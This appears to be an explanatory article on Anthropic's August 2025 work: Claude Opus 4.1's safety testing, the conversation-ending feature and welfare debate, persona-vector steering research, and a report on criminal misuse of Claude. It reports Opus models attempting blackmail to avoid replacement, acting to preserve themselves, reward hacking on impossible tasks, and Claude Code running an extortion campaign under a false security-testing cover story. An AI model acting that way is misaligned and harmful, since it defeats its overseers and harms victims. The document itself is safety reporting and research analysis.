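# Anthropic in August 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, persona vectors and the joint evaluation with OpenAI

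## What was Claude Opus 4.1, and why could it end conversations?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. It makes Claude, a family of large language models that people use in a chat app, in a coding tool called Claude Code, and through a programming interface (API) that other companies use to build products. In May 2025 it released the Claude 4 models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller, cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.

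When Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) bases the safeguards a model needs on the dangerous capabilities it may have, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model's capabilities required them.

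Anthropic's main announcements of August 2025 were these:

- 1 August: research on persona vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits.
- 5 August: the release of Claude Opus 4.1.
- 15 August: a feature that lets Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 end some conversations.
- 27 August: a report on criminal misuse of Claude, a national security advisory council, and the results of alignment tests that Anthropic and OpenAI had run on each other's models. OpenAI's tests covered Opus 4 and not the newer Opus 4.1.

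### A small update

*Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) presented the model as an upgrade to Opus 4 for coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools such as a command line. Anthropic led with a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software that a model has to fix, up from 72.5% for Opus 4. The gain is ten more problems solved, about the size of the sampling error on a test of this size.

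In *Claude Opus 4.1*, the software developer Willison (2025) compared the company's scores for the two models. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, the score rose from 39.2% to 43.3%. On the airline part of TAU-bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent and has to follow the airline's rules, the score fell from 59.6% to 56.0%. Five other scores rose by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Willison called the gains very small and thought the version number described them accurately. The price stayed at $15 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $75 per million of output.

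Some customers reported larger improvements. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, reported a gain of one standard deviation on its own benchmark of junior developers' work, roughly the same as the gain from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Anthropic picked these reports for its own announcement, so they are weak evidence, though a model can improve at everyday coding in ways that the public benchmarks miss.

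The size of the update mattered for safety testing because the RSP requires a full round of tests only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through them. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) says a model qualifies if it is notably more capable on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. The policy equates the first condition with a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Opus 4, and Anthropic judged that it met neither condition, so the policy did not require further testing.

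Anthropic ran some tests anyway, all of them automated. It skipped red-teaming by experts and human uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. It also left out one of its two internal test suites for AI research, its survey of how staff use the model, and new assessments by outside government partners. Most of the remaining tests concerned ASL-4, the next level up, where the threats include substantially helping a state's weapons programme and fully automating a junior researcher's job at Anthropic.

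Opus 4.1 performed about as well as Opus 4. It solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard software problems, against 16.6 for Opus 4, and 18 of 35 hacking challenges, against 16, where one success in 30 attempts counted as a solution. It did worse on several AI research tasks. Its best attempt at speeding up a piece of low-level code made the code 58 times faster, compared with 73 times for Opus 4. These results support Anthropic's view that the update was incremental. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous either model was, because Anthropic left out the tests with human participants, which were the most likely to show that.

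### The safety tests

In the simplest tests, Anthropic sent the model single requests, all in English, and scored the replies. When a request broke the company's usage policy, Opus 4.1 gave a harmless answer 98.76% of the time, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, so the rate of harmful answers fell by more than half. Both models refused fewer than one in a thousand innocent requests.

This improvement did not extend to agentic work. When it could control a computer or use coding tools, Opus 4.1 complied with malicious requests about as often as Opus 4. It was also about as vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a pop-up.

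Anthropic's main alignment test used a version of Opus 4 as an automated auditor, which played the user and the surroundings to probe how another model behaves. The auditor had 290 seed instructions, each describing a scenario, such as a user wanting help to acquire nuclear weapons or the model under test getting a chance to modify its own safeguards. It improvised four conversations of 24 to 64 turns from each seed, producing 1,160 transcripts for each model tested. Each transcript received a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight traits, including deception, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse.

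The clearest change was that Opus 4.1 cooperated less with egregious misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or drug synthesis. The share of transcripts that scored above 5 on this trait was about 25% lower, in relative terms, than for Opus 4. Anthropic warned readers not to rely on the absolute scores, which depend heavily on the scenarios the auditor ran. The auditor also belonged to the same family as the models it examined and may have shared their blind spots.

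The two models looked similar on the other traits. In extreme scenarios, Opus 4.1 still acted to preserve itself and tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic noticed slightly more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, though only where the clues were obvious. Anthropic considered this a concern in itself, because a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. The eight traits did not include sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but staff who read a selection of transcripts thought it was about as common in both models.

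In a separate simulation, blackmail was the model's only way to stay in operation. The scenario comes from Anthropic's earlier work on what it calls agentic misalignment. The model handles email at a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Both attempted blackmail at rates the company called concerning, as did nearly every other model it had tested, including competitors' models.

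These results don't establish how much risk the models posed in actual use. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed that summer's models, mainly Opus 4, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They found a very low but not completely negligible risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. An internal team and METR, an independent evaluation nonprofit, agreed with that risk estimate but questioned some of the argument and evidence.

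Reward hacking, a more ordinary fault, means meeting the letter of a task, such as passing its tests, without doing what the user meant. Anthropic measured it partly with coding problems that tempt a model to write code for the visible tests alone, and partly with Claude Code tasks made impossible by a bug or a missing component. The honest response to an impossible task is to report that it can't be completed. Anthropic ran the impossible tasks twice, the second time with an instruction to write only general solutions and not to hack the tests.

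| Rate of reward hacking | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting coding problems, scored by a classifier | 12% | 9% | 4% | 44% |
| Tempting coding problems, scored with hidden tests | 14% | 13% | 12% | 23% |
| Impossible tasks, no instruction | 52% | 51% | 51% | 78% |
| Impossible tasks, instruction not to hack | 18% | 19% | 7% | 80% |

All three Claude 4 models did far better than Sonnet 3.7, on which the instruction had no useful effect. Opus 4.1 did slightly better than Opus 4 on some measures and slightly worse on others. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to hack in real use.

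The 19% for Opus 4 is a correction that Anthropic made in a footnote. The May system card had given 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4, but the correct figures were 19% and 7%. For more than two months, anyone choosing between the two models had reason to think that Opus 4 hacked against instructions less often than Sonnet 4, when it did so more often.

### How the conversation-ending feature worked

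Ten days after the release, Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) that it had given both Opus models a way to end conversations in its consumer chat apps.

Claude could end a chat when a user persisted with harmful requests or abuse, but only after it had refused and tried more than once to redirect the conversation, and no hope of a useful exchange remained. It could also end a chat when the user explicitly asked it to. Anthropic instructed Claude not to use the ability when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

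Once Claude ended a chat, the user could not send new messages in it. The user could still start a new chat immediately, and their other conversations were unaffected. They could also edit an earlier message in the ended chat and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic kept that option so that users would not lose long and important conversations.

The feature was a weak barrier to jailbreakers, the people who try to talk models out of their safeguards, because they could edit the last message and try again. Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* had opened by suggesting that it might put an end to the jailbreaking community. The feature was also not easy to trigger. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes its reporter's attempt to do so, during which Claude kept chatting.

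Anthropic said its reason was mainly model welfare, the question of whether an AI model has interests that matter morally and what to do if it might. Before releasing Opus 4, the company studied the model's preferences through its self-reports and behavior. Anthropic reported that the model had a strong preference against harmful tasks and showed a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. When Opus 4 could end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones. The harmful requests included ones for sexual content involving children and for information that would enable terrorism.

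For Opus 4.1, Anthropic only checked for changes. It scored the auditor's transcripts on four more measures: positive feeling, negative feeling, spiritual declarations and admirable conduct. Expressions of feeling were rare and had not clearly changed. Anthropic took no confident position on whether such statements reflect conscious feelings, and said it was highly uncertain about Claude's moral status, now or in the future.

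### A cheap precaution and its critics

The case for the feature does not depend on Claude being conscious. If there is some chance that a model can suffer, and letting it leave abusive conversations has almost no downside, it makes sense to let it leave. Eleos, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare and has interviewed Claude for Anthropic, took this position in *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights*, tentatively supporting the feature while doubting that Claude is conscious. Eleos favours measures that are useful for more than welfare, have few downsides or risks, and leave options open as knowledge improves.

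That essay was a reply to Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher who had attacked the idea in September 2025 in *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*, on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel's first complaint is that a language model may be like an actor playing a part, whose lines reveal nothing about any inner life behind them. Claude has told him at various times that it has a house on Cape Cod and can eat hickory nuts. Even someone who thinks a model might be conscious, he argues, has no good reason to treat its statements as accurate introspection.

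The point applies especially to Anthropic's findings, because the company trains Claude to refuse requests for child abuse material or help with terrorism, and a model trained this way will produce reluctant text whether or not it feels anything. Eleos concedes most of this and describes itself as in "heated agreement" with Hoel about consciousness. But it argues that taking a precaution against a possibility does not require the self-reports to be true.

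Hoel also thinks the benefit is trivial. He argues that the worst conversations already break the terms of service, so the company should be ending them anyway, and only the other conversations can count in favour of a right to leave. As examples of those, he cites tests in which models that were free to leave did so when a user asked for a picture of a bee or asked to call the model "bro". Anthropic's rule would not allow an exit in either case, since it requires repeated abuse and repeated attempts to redirect. His argument still applies, though, because a stricter rule overlaps more with conduct the company already forbids, so the welfare rationale adds less.

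Hoel worries more about people. Some users already believe that a chatbot loves them or has made them a great scientist, and a company that treats its model as something that might need protection could feed such delusions and might also profit from them. Hoel quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had given a similar warning in August about AI that only seems conscious. On the other side, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, thinks that people who abuse AI systems may become more likely to abuse each other. Hoel replies that one could say the same of violent video games.

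Neither side has data on how this feature affected users. Anthropic said the vast majority would never see it, so any effect on public belief probably came from the announcement and the press coverage. Eleos's test of "little downside" should count any such effect as a downside, but nobody has measured it.

In *Claude's Right to Die*, the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman (2025) object from the opposite direction. They take AI welfare seriously and regard the feature as the first product decision any company had made because of it, but they question whom it benefits. Anthropic trained one model, and each chat runs a separate instance of it. Instances do not share information across chats, will compete against one another in experiments, and can behave differently depending on the prompt. They conclude that if anything here has beliefs and desires of its own, it is the instance, which lasts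 as long as its conversation. An instance that ends a chat may therefore be ending its own life, although Anthropic had described the choice to it as a harmless exit. They compare this to selling people a gadget that gets them out of awkward conversations without telling them that it kills them.

The paper acknowledges that its argument also applies to users, who end an instance whenever they leave a chat for good, and Anthropic's business depends on their being free to do so. On this view, an instance that exits loses only the further turns the abusive user would have given it. A saved chat that someone later resumes might also be closer to dreamless sleep than to death. Still, the objection exposes a gap in the case for exits as a precaution with little downside. That case assumes we know which option is kinder to the model, and it is hard to see how anyone could know if the model's own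 statements are unreliable.

### What happened afterwards

Anthropic kept the feature. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. It lists the ability to end abusive chats, which "some Claude models" had in the chat app, among the first steps the company had taken partly for Claude's wellbeing. Anthropic still called Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. Fortune (2026) noted that this stance set the company apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic, unlike other labs, had an internal model welfare team.

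In April 2026 Anthropic interviewed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, for its system card. According to a summary of that card, *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, one of the model's consistent concerns was that Claude Code had no tool for ending conversations. By May Anthropic had extended the feature to Claude Code, as Kuber Mehta reports in *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*.

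Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, also expressed a wish to be able to end interactions with abusive users. Sherwood News took this to mean that it couldn't, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Fable and Mythos* that it already could. The system card described the wish as one for "a minimal form of control rather than as relief from distress", which fits poorly with the 2025 reasoning, a large part of which was the model's apparent distress.

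Doubts about self-reports have also grown. Mythos 5 has expressed scepticism about its reports of its own states. Anthropic measured emotion-related patterns inside the network and found more joy and less fear when a question came with an introduction from the model welfare team. Mowshowitz thinks the obvious explanation is that training teaches the model to show positive emotions when it detects a test, though he allows that it may simply be responding to the absence of a user in trouble.

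Opus 4.1 is no longer available on the platforms Anthropic runs. According to the company's page *Model deprecations*, Anthropic told developers on 5 June 2026 to move to Claude Opus 4.8, and retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after its release. It had retired Opus 4 on 15 June. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of the models it has deployed (the numbers that make up the trained network) for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete them.

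## What are persona vectors, and what can they do?

Four days before it released Opus 4.1, Anthropic published a method for measuring and changing a language model's character through its internal activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) credits the research to participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which the company's staff mentor outside researchers. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was the mentor, and his co-authors were Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight and Owain Evans. They ran their experiments on two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not on Claude.

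The research on persona vectors addresses unintended changes in a model's character. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, declared love for users and threatened them with blackmail. In April 2025, a change to the training of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it so sycophantic that it endorsed harmful behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*.

### Traits as directions

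A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which adds its own results to the numbers. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, and each token has thousands of activations at every layer.

A list of two numbers gives a point on a map, and a list of thousands gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed way of changing the numbers, raising some and lowering others. Models plausibly represent some properties as directions because their layers read the list largely by taking weighted sums of its entries, and a weighted sum is enough to measure how far the list extends in a given direction. Researchers had already found directions for sentiment and for refusing requests, so it was reasonable to guess that character traits had them too.

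To find the direction for a trait, a researcher supplies its name and a short description. A language model then writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", along with questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the pipeline discards answers that did not follow their instruction. For each layer, it averages the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtracts one average from the other:

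*v* = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so what they share, such as the topic, largely cancels out. The result, *v*, is the persona vector.

To measure the trait in new activations *h*, the researcher projects them onto the vector:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*|

The dot product *h* · *v* multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and |*v*| is the vector's length. Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

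new *h* = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* pushes the model towards the trait and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has three activations instead of thousands, and that they average (2, 1, 0) with the trait and (0, 1, 1) without it. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0, −1), which has length √5. If the model produces the activations (1, 3, −1), their dot product with the vector is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the projection is 3/√5, about 1.34. The two averages project to about 1.79 and −0.45, so by this measure the new activations are much closer to the average with the trait. Steering with *α* = −0.5 changes them to (0, 3, −0.5) and reduces the projection to about 0.22. The middle activation stays at 3 because its average is the same with and without the trait.

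The researchers tested whether a vector causes its trait or is only a by-product by steering the models with it. Adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and the hallucination vector produced made-up facts. The team focused on these three traits but also experimented with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They do not know why a vector taken from finished answers also influences new ones. In a forum summary of the paper, also titled *Persona vectors*, they suggest that a persona persists over many tokens, so its recent expression predicts what comes next.

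### Monitoring conversations and screening data

The simplest use is to monitor the projection during a conversation. The researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the projection rose before the model gave an evil, sycophantic or hallucinated answer. A developer could intervene at that point, or warn the user that the model may not be answering candidly.

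Monitoring takes little computation, but it requires access to the activations, which customers of a closed model like Claude do not have. The test was also fairly easy, because the prompts were written to produce the traits.

The same measurement can screen data before training. For each prompt in a dataset, the researchers subtracted the projection of the model's own answer from the projection of the dataset's answer. They call the average result the projection difference. A large positive value means that training on the data would shift the model towards the trait. The projection difference predicted fairly well which of their datasets would induce which traits.

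The researchers also tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of real chatbot conversations. Training on the samples with the highest projection difference for a trait produced more of that trait than training on random samples, and the lowest-scoring samples usually had the opposite effect. The pattern held even after a language model filtered out samples that openly showed the trait. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay tended to activate the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

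Screening takes more compute than monitoring because the model has to write its own answer to every prompt. A sample with a high score may still be useful. For example, a developer who threw out all the roleplay would presumably get a model that is worse at roleplay.

### Steering after training and during it

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's character in ways its developer did not want. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. The Fellows built datasets that had this kind of effect. Models trained on one of them, a set of maths problems with wrong answers, became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination.

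Subtracting the vector after training reduced the unwanted traits but also lowered scores on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. The researchers then tried a less intuitive method they call preventative steering, in which they added the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards.

This can work because training adjusts a model's weights to make the training answers more likely. If an evil character would give those answers more readily, training can easily fit the data by making the model more evil. When the evil vector is already added, training pushes the weights less in that direction. Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. In the Fellows' tests, it limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

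MMLU can miss other kinds of damage, however. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but they also lowered accuracy on the new facts, to 79% with preventative steering and 37% with steering after training.

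They also tried the method on correct medical answers, which don't induce bad traits. MMLU scores barely changed, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. The weights had apparently moved away from the traits to compensate for the added vector. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) explain the method this way in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

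Kaczér and colleagues independently tested preventative steering by fine-tuning Qwen models on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering with an evil vector cut emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6%, and computing the vector took less than one GPU-hour. The steering did not stop the model from learning harmless tasks from examples, such as answering questions in Faroese.

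Adding the evil vector interfered with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. A small Qwen model normally improved from 66% to 91% on school maths problems. With the vector added at low strength it stayed at 66%, and at the strength used in the other experiments it fell to 38%. This is plausibly because the model makes its attempts with the vector switched on, so the vector distorts what it learns from. The experiment was small, with one model and 100 test problems, but the limitation is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

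There are simpler alternatives. Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix in 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples, chosen because misaligned models gave them a low probability. This cut misalignment by 94.3%, and mixing in randomly chosen examples did not hinder reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes adding an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts. The rationale is similar to that of preventative steering, but the method requires no access to activations. It did not harm the maths training either, but it reduced misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by only about a third to a half. The instruction may also become a trigger for bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that when the same instruction appears in a later test, the model can behave worse than one that never had the treatment.

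None of this showed whether a model trained with preventative steering would still refuse harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested this on the two original models and a larger Qwen in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026). The effect depended on the trait. When they trained the smaller Qwen on hallucination data, it complied with 72.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and strong preventative steering cut this to 4.4%. For Llama and sycophancy, steering raised compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed both changes.

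The method also removed less of the trait than the earlier results suggested. Even at the highest strength, the hallucination measure stayed at 70% or more in all three models. Tang and colleagues steered one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain some of the difference. Each of Tang's results comes from a single run.

### Other models and other traits

The basic finding also holds in other models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted working vectors from OLMo-3 and Apertus, two open models whose developers also published checkpoints from partway through training. In OLMo-3, vectors for traits such as evil appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. This suggests that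 later training mostly adjusts how strongly a model expresses a persona it could already produce.

Anthropic claimed that the method works in principle for any trait, given only a definition, but later work found limits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Steering did little for traits the models already showed strongly, including all nine related to agentic work, such as being resourceful. The pipeline had nothing to average for the evil trait on gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any evil answers, but a vector from a fine-tuned version still worked on the original. Steering two traits at once sometimes weakened both. A full search over layers and steering strengths took around 10 GPU-hours per trait, far more than computing a single vector.

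In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found similarly uneven results when they steered the two models from the original research toward 36 writing styles. A formal tone was easy to induce, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Many vectors also had a weaker effect when the task changed from short questions to summaries or emails. A vector that works in its original setting may therefore need to be tested again in each new one.

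### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector tracks one trait, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. Their project also came partly out of the Fellows program and included Lindsey. They had three larger open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and computed a vector for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the helpful assistant that companies train models to be. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activations when it responds normally, minus its average activations across the roles.

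In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, a user who was coming to believe that the AI was conscious said that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, a form of steering that acts only when it is needed:

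new *h* = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, and *τ* is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection falls below *τ*, the formula adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up to *τ*; otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a bad character, without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Anthropic's own summary, *Assistant axis*, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, which probably inflates the measured reduction a little.

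Drift is a problem for persona vectors as well. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 paper, reports that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed when it was extracted again from models playing different personas. The effects of steering and the accuracy of monitoring also changed with the persona. Developers most need a monitor when a model drifts away from its normal assistant persona, but a monitor built on that persona may become less reliable as the model drifts.

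A vector taken from a model can still steer it after retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B misaligned by training it on risky financial data, then steered it with an honesty vector from the original model. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46% to as much as 79%, above the original model's 56%, but at least a fifth of its answers to a separate set of questions were still misaligned.

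### Use in production models

VentureBeat interpreted Anthropic as suggesting that it would use persona vectors to improve future versions of Claude. But in the sentence VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic says only that the vectors give "some handle" on where personalities come from and how to control them. Anthropic has examined activations in its own models, as in the emotion measurements on Claude Mythos 5, but those measurements don't show that it steers Claude with persona vectors.

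*Conditional misalignment* said in April 2026 that AI companies did not commonly use preventative steering in production training. Lu and colleagues described using preventative steering and activation capping in production as open challenges. They had not tested any frontier or reasoning models, and they thought a single direction probably does not capture the whole assistant persona.

Larger models may also learn to counteract steering. A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, reports that Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, already shows some ability to recover from it. The post advises developers against safety plans that depend on steering, and calls for better experiments on larger models.

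## How was Claude misused, and what was the national security council for?

On 27 August, Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes ten cases of people deliberately using Claude to do harm, from data theft to romance scams. A dedicated team at the company had investigated the cases. The report followed Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which came out in April.

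Anthropic's two main conclusions were that criminals who had previously asked AI models for advice were now using them to carry out attacks, and that people with few technical skills could commit crimes that used to take years of training. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger.

### Extortion with a coding agent

Most of the evidence for that shift comes from an extortion operation that Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002. One criminal used Claude Code to break into networks and steal data, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than encrypting the victims' files and selling them the key, as in ordinary ransomware. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic also says they occasionally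 exceeded $500,000.

The report's name for this is vibe hacking: using an AI coding agent to carry out intrusions on victims' networks.

The criminal set the aim, which was money, and gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions. The file set out the criminal's preferred methods and a way of prioritising targets. It also gave a cover story, that the criminal was testing the security of networks under official contracts. Professional testers make many of the same requests, so it is hard to tell from the text alone whether such a claim is true.

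By Anthropic's account, Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, supported the break-ins as they happened, and wrote malware. It chose which data to take. It then analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that cited figures from those records and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also planned other ways to make money, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people in it.

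How far Claude acted alone is less clear. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. But the report also describes Claude as giving guidance and real-time assistance, which suggests the criminal was at the keyboard for at least some of the work. Anthropic did not say how many steps the criminal approved, corrected or did by hand.

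### Remote workers, a ransomware seller and spies

North Korea has long placed IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities. The FBI estimates that these schemes bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic found operatives using Claude to invent work histories, write applications, get help during coding tests and then do the work they had been hired for. Frontend development, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61% of their activity. Other programming and scripting made up 26%, interview preparation 10% and backend development 3%. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job.

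Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write code, fix bugs or even communicate professionally without Claude. If so, North Korea no longer has to train each worker for years before sending them out. The percentages don't establish that the workers are this dependent on Claude, since a competent developer might also use it mainly for frontend work. The workers' questions would be better evidence. In the published examples, a user asks how to use Outlook and what a smiley means, but Anthropic labels these examples as simulated.

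The summary that Anthropic (2025) posted alongside the report was also less careful about sourcing. It presented the workers' jobs at Fortune 500 companies as among Anthropic's own findings, while the full report attributes that detail to public reporting.

A seller based in Britain, active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, used Claude to build ransomware. The seller offered it as ransomware-as-a-service, in which a developer sells the tools and other criminals carry out the attacks. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or fixed the encryption without Claude. It called the malware capable but did not say how many buyers or victims there were.

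Claude also helped people who already had the skills. An actor whom Anthropic identified as Chinese, with methods resembling those of state-backed hackers, used it in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese targets. The actor appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems, probably to collect intelligence. Claude served as a programmer, analyst and adviser. Anthropic found that the actor had used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do, such as gaining access and stealing data. That count doesn't measure how much difference Claude made at any stage.

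A Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well had Claude write malware designed to avoid detection. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

The remaining four cases were frauds. In one, a criminal used Claude to build profiles of victims from stolen browsing data. The other three cases involved a shop for stolen payment cards, a romance scam bot and a service selling false identities.

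### How Anthropic caught them

In one case Anthropic acted before any misuse took place. A North Korean group known for infecting software developers through fake job interviews created four accounts on 22 October 2024. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the other two without having sent a prompt from any of the four.

The group had made this easy by using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. The group also continued its campaign without Claude. Outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims of the campaign.

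| Case | How Anthropic found it | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion (GTG-2002) | Staff looking for threats | Began building a classifier for this activity; added another detection method |
| North Korean remote workers | Public reporting, then private intelligence sharing | Improved its tools for storing and matching known signs of the scheme |
| Ransomware seller | Not stated | Added ways to detect users uploading, modifying or generating malware |
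| Campaign against Vietnam | Staff looking for threats | Added monitoring and new detection systems |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, its privacy-preserving tool for analysing how people use Claude | Not stated |
| Fake job interviews | Automated checks on new accounts | Not stated |

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the extortion, the remote workers and the ransomware, and shared technical details with partners or the authorities. But in most of these cases, it acted after people had already used Claude to commit crimes. It found two of the most serious cases through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, which depends on staff looking in the right place.

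### How far to trust the report

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic did not name the 17 organisations, so nobody can compare its account with theirs. The ransom notes, instructions and chats it published are simulations that its team wrote. Some evidence does come from other sources, including the ransomware seller's forum posts, the samples on VirusTotal and the FBI's work on North Korean workers.

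Anthropic's incentives were mixed, because a report that criminals rely on Claude is embarrassing but also advertises the model's capability and the company's vigilance. *Threat report*, an article on the German technology news site heise, remarked on how bluntly Anthropic described the harm its product had done. It said Anthropic's report stood out from those of other AI companies because it gave specific details of real events, while theirs remained vague.

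The larger gap is that the report doesn't estimate how much misuse goes undetected. Ten selected cases can show that a kind of crime is possible, but not how common it is or whether it is growing. They also don't show what the same people would have managed with another model, or without one. That matters most for Anthropic's conclusion about unskilled criminals. It inferred the North Korean workers' and the ransomware seller's lack of skill from their conversations with Claude, but people also ask a model for help with things they could do themselves.

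Anthropic said it published the cases to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defences. It thought the cases probably reflected how criminals were using all the leading models. This is plausible, since nothing about the crimes was specific to Claude, but Anthropic's report contains no data from other companies.

### What the later reports add

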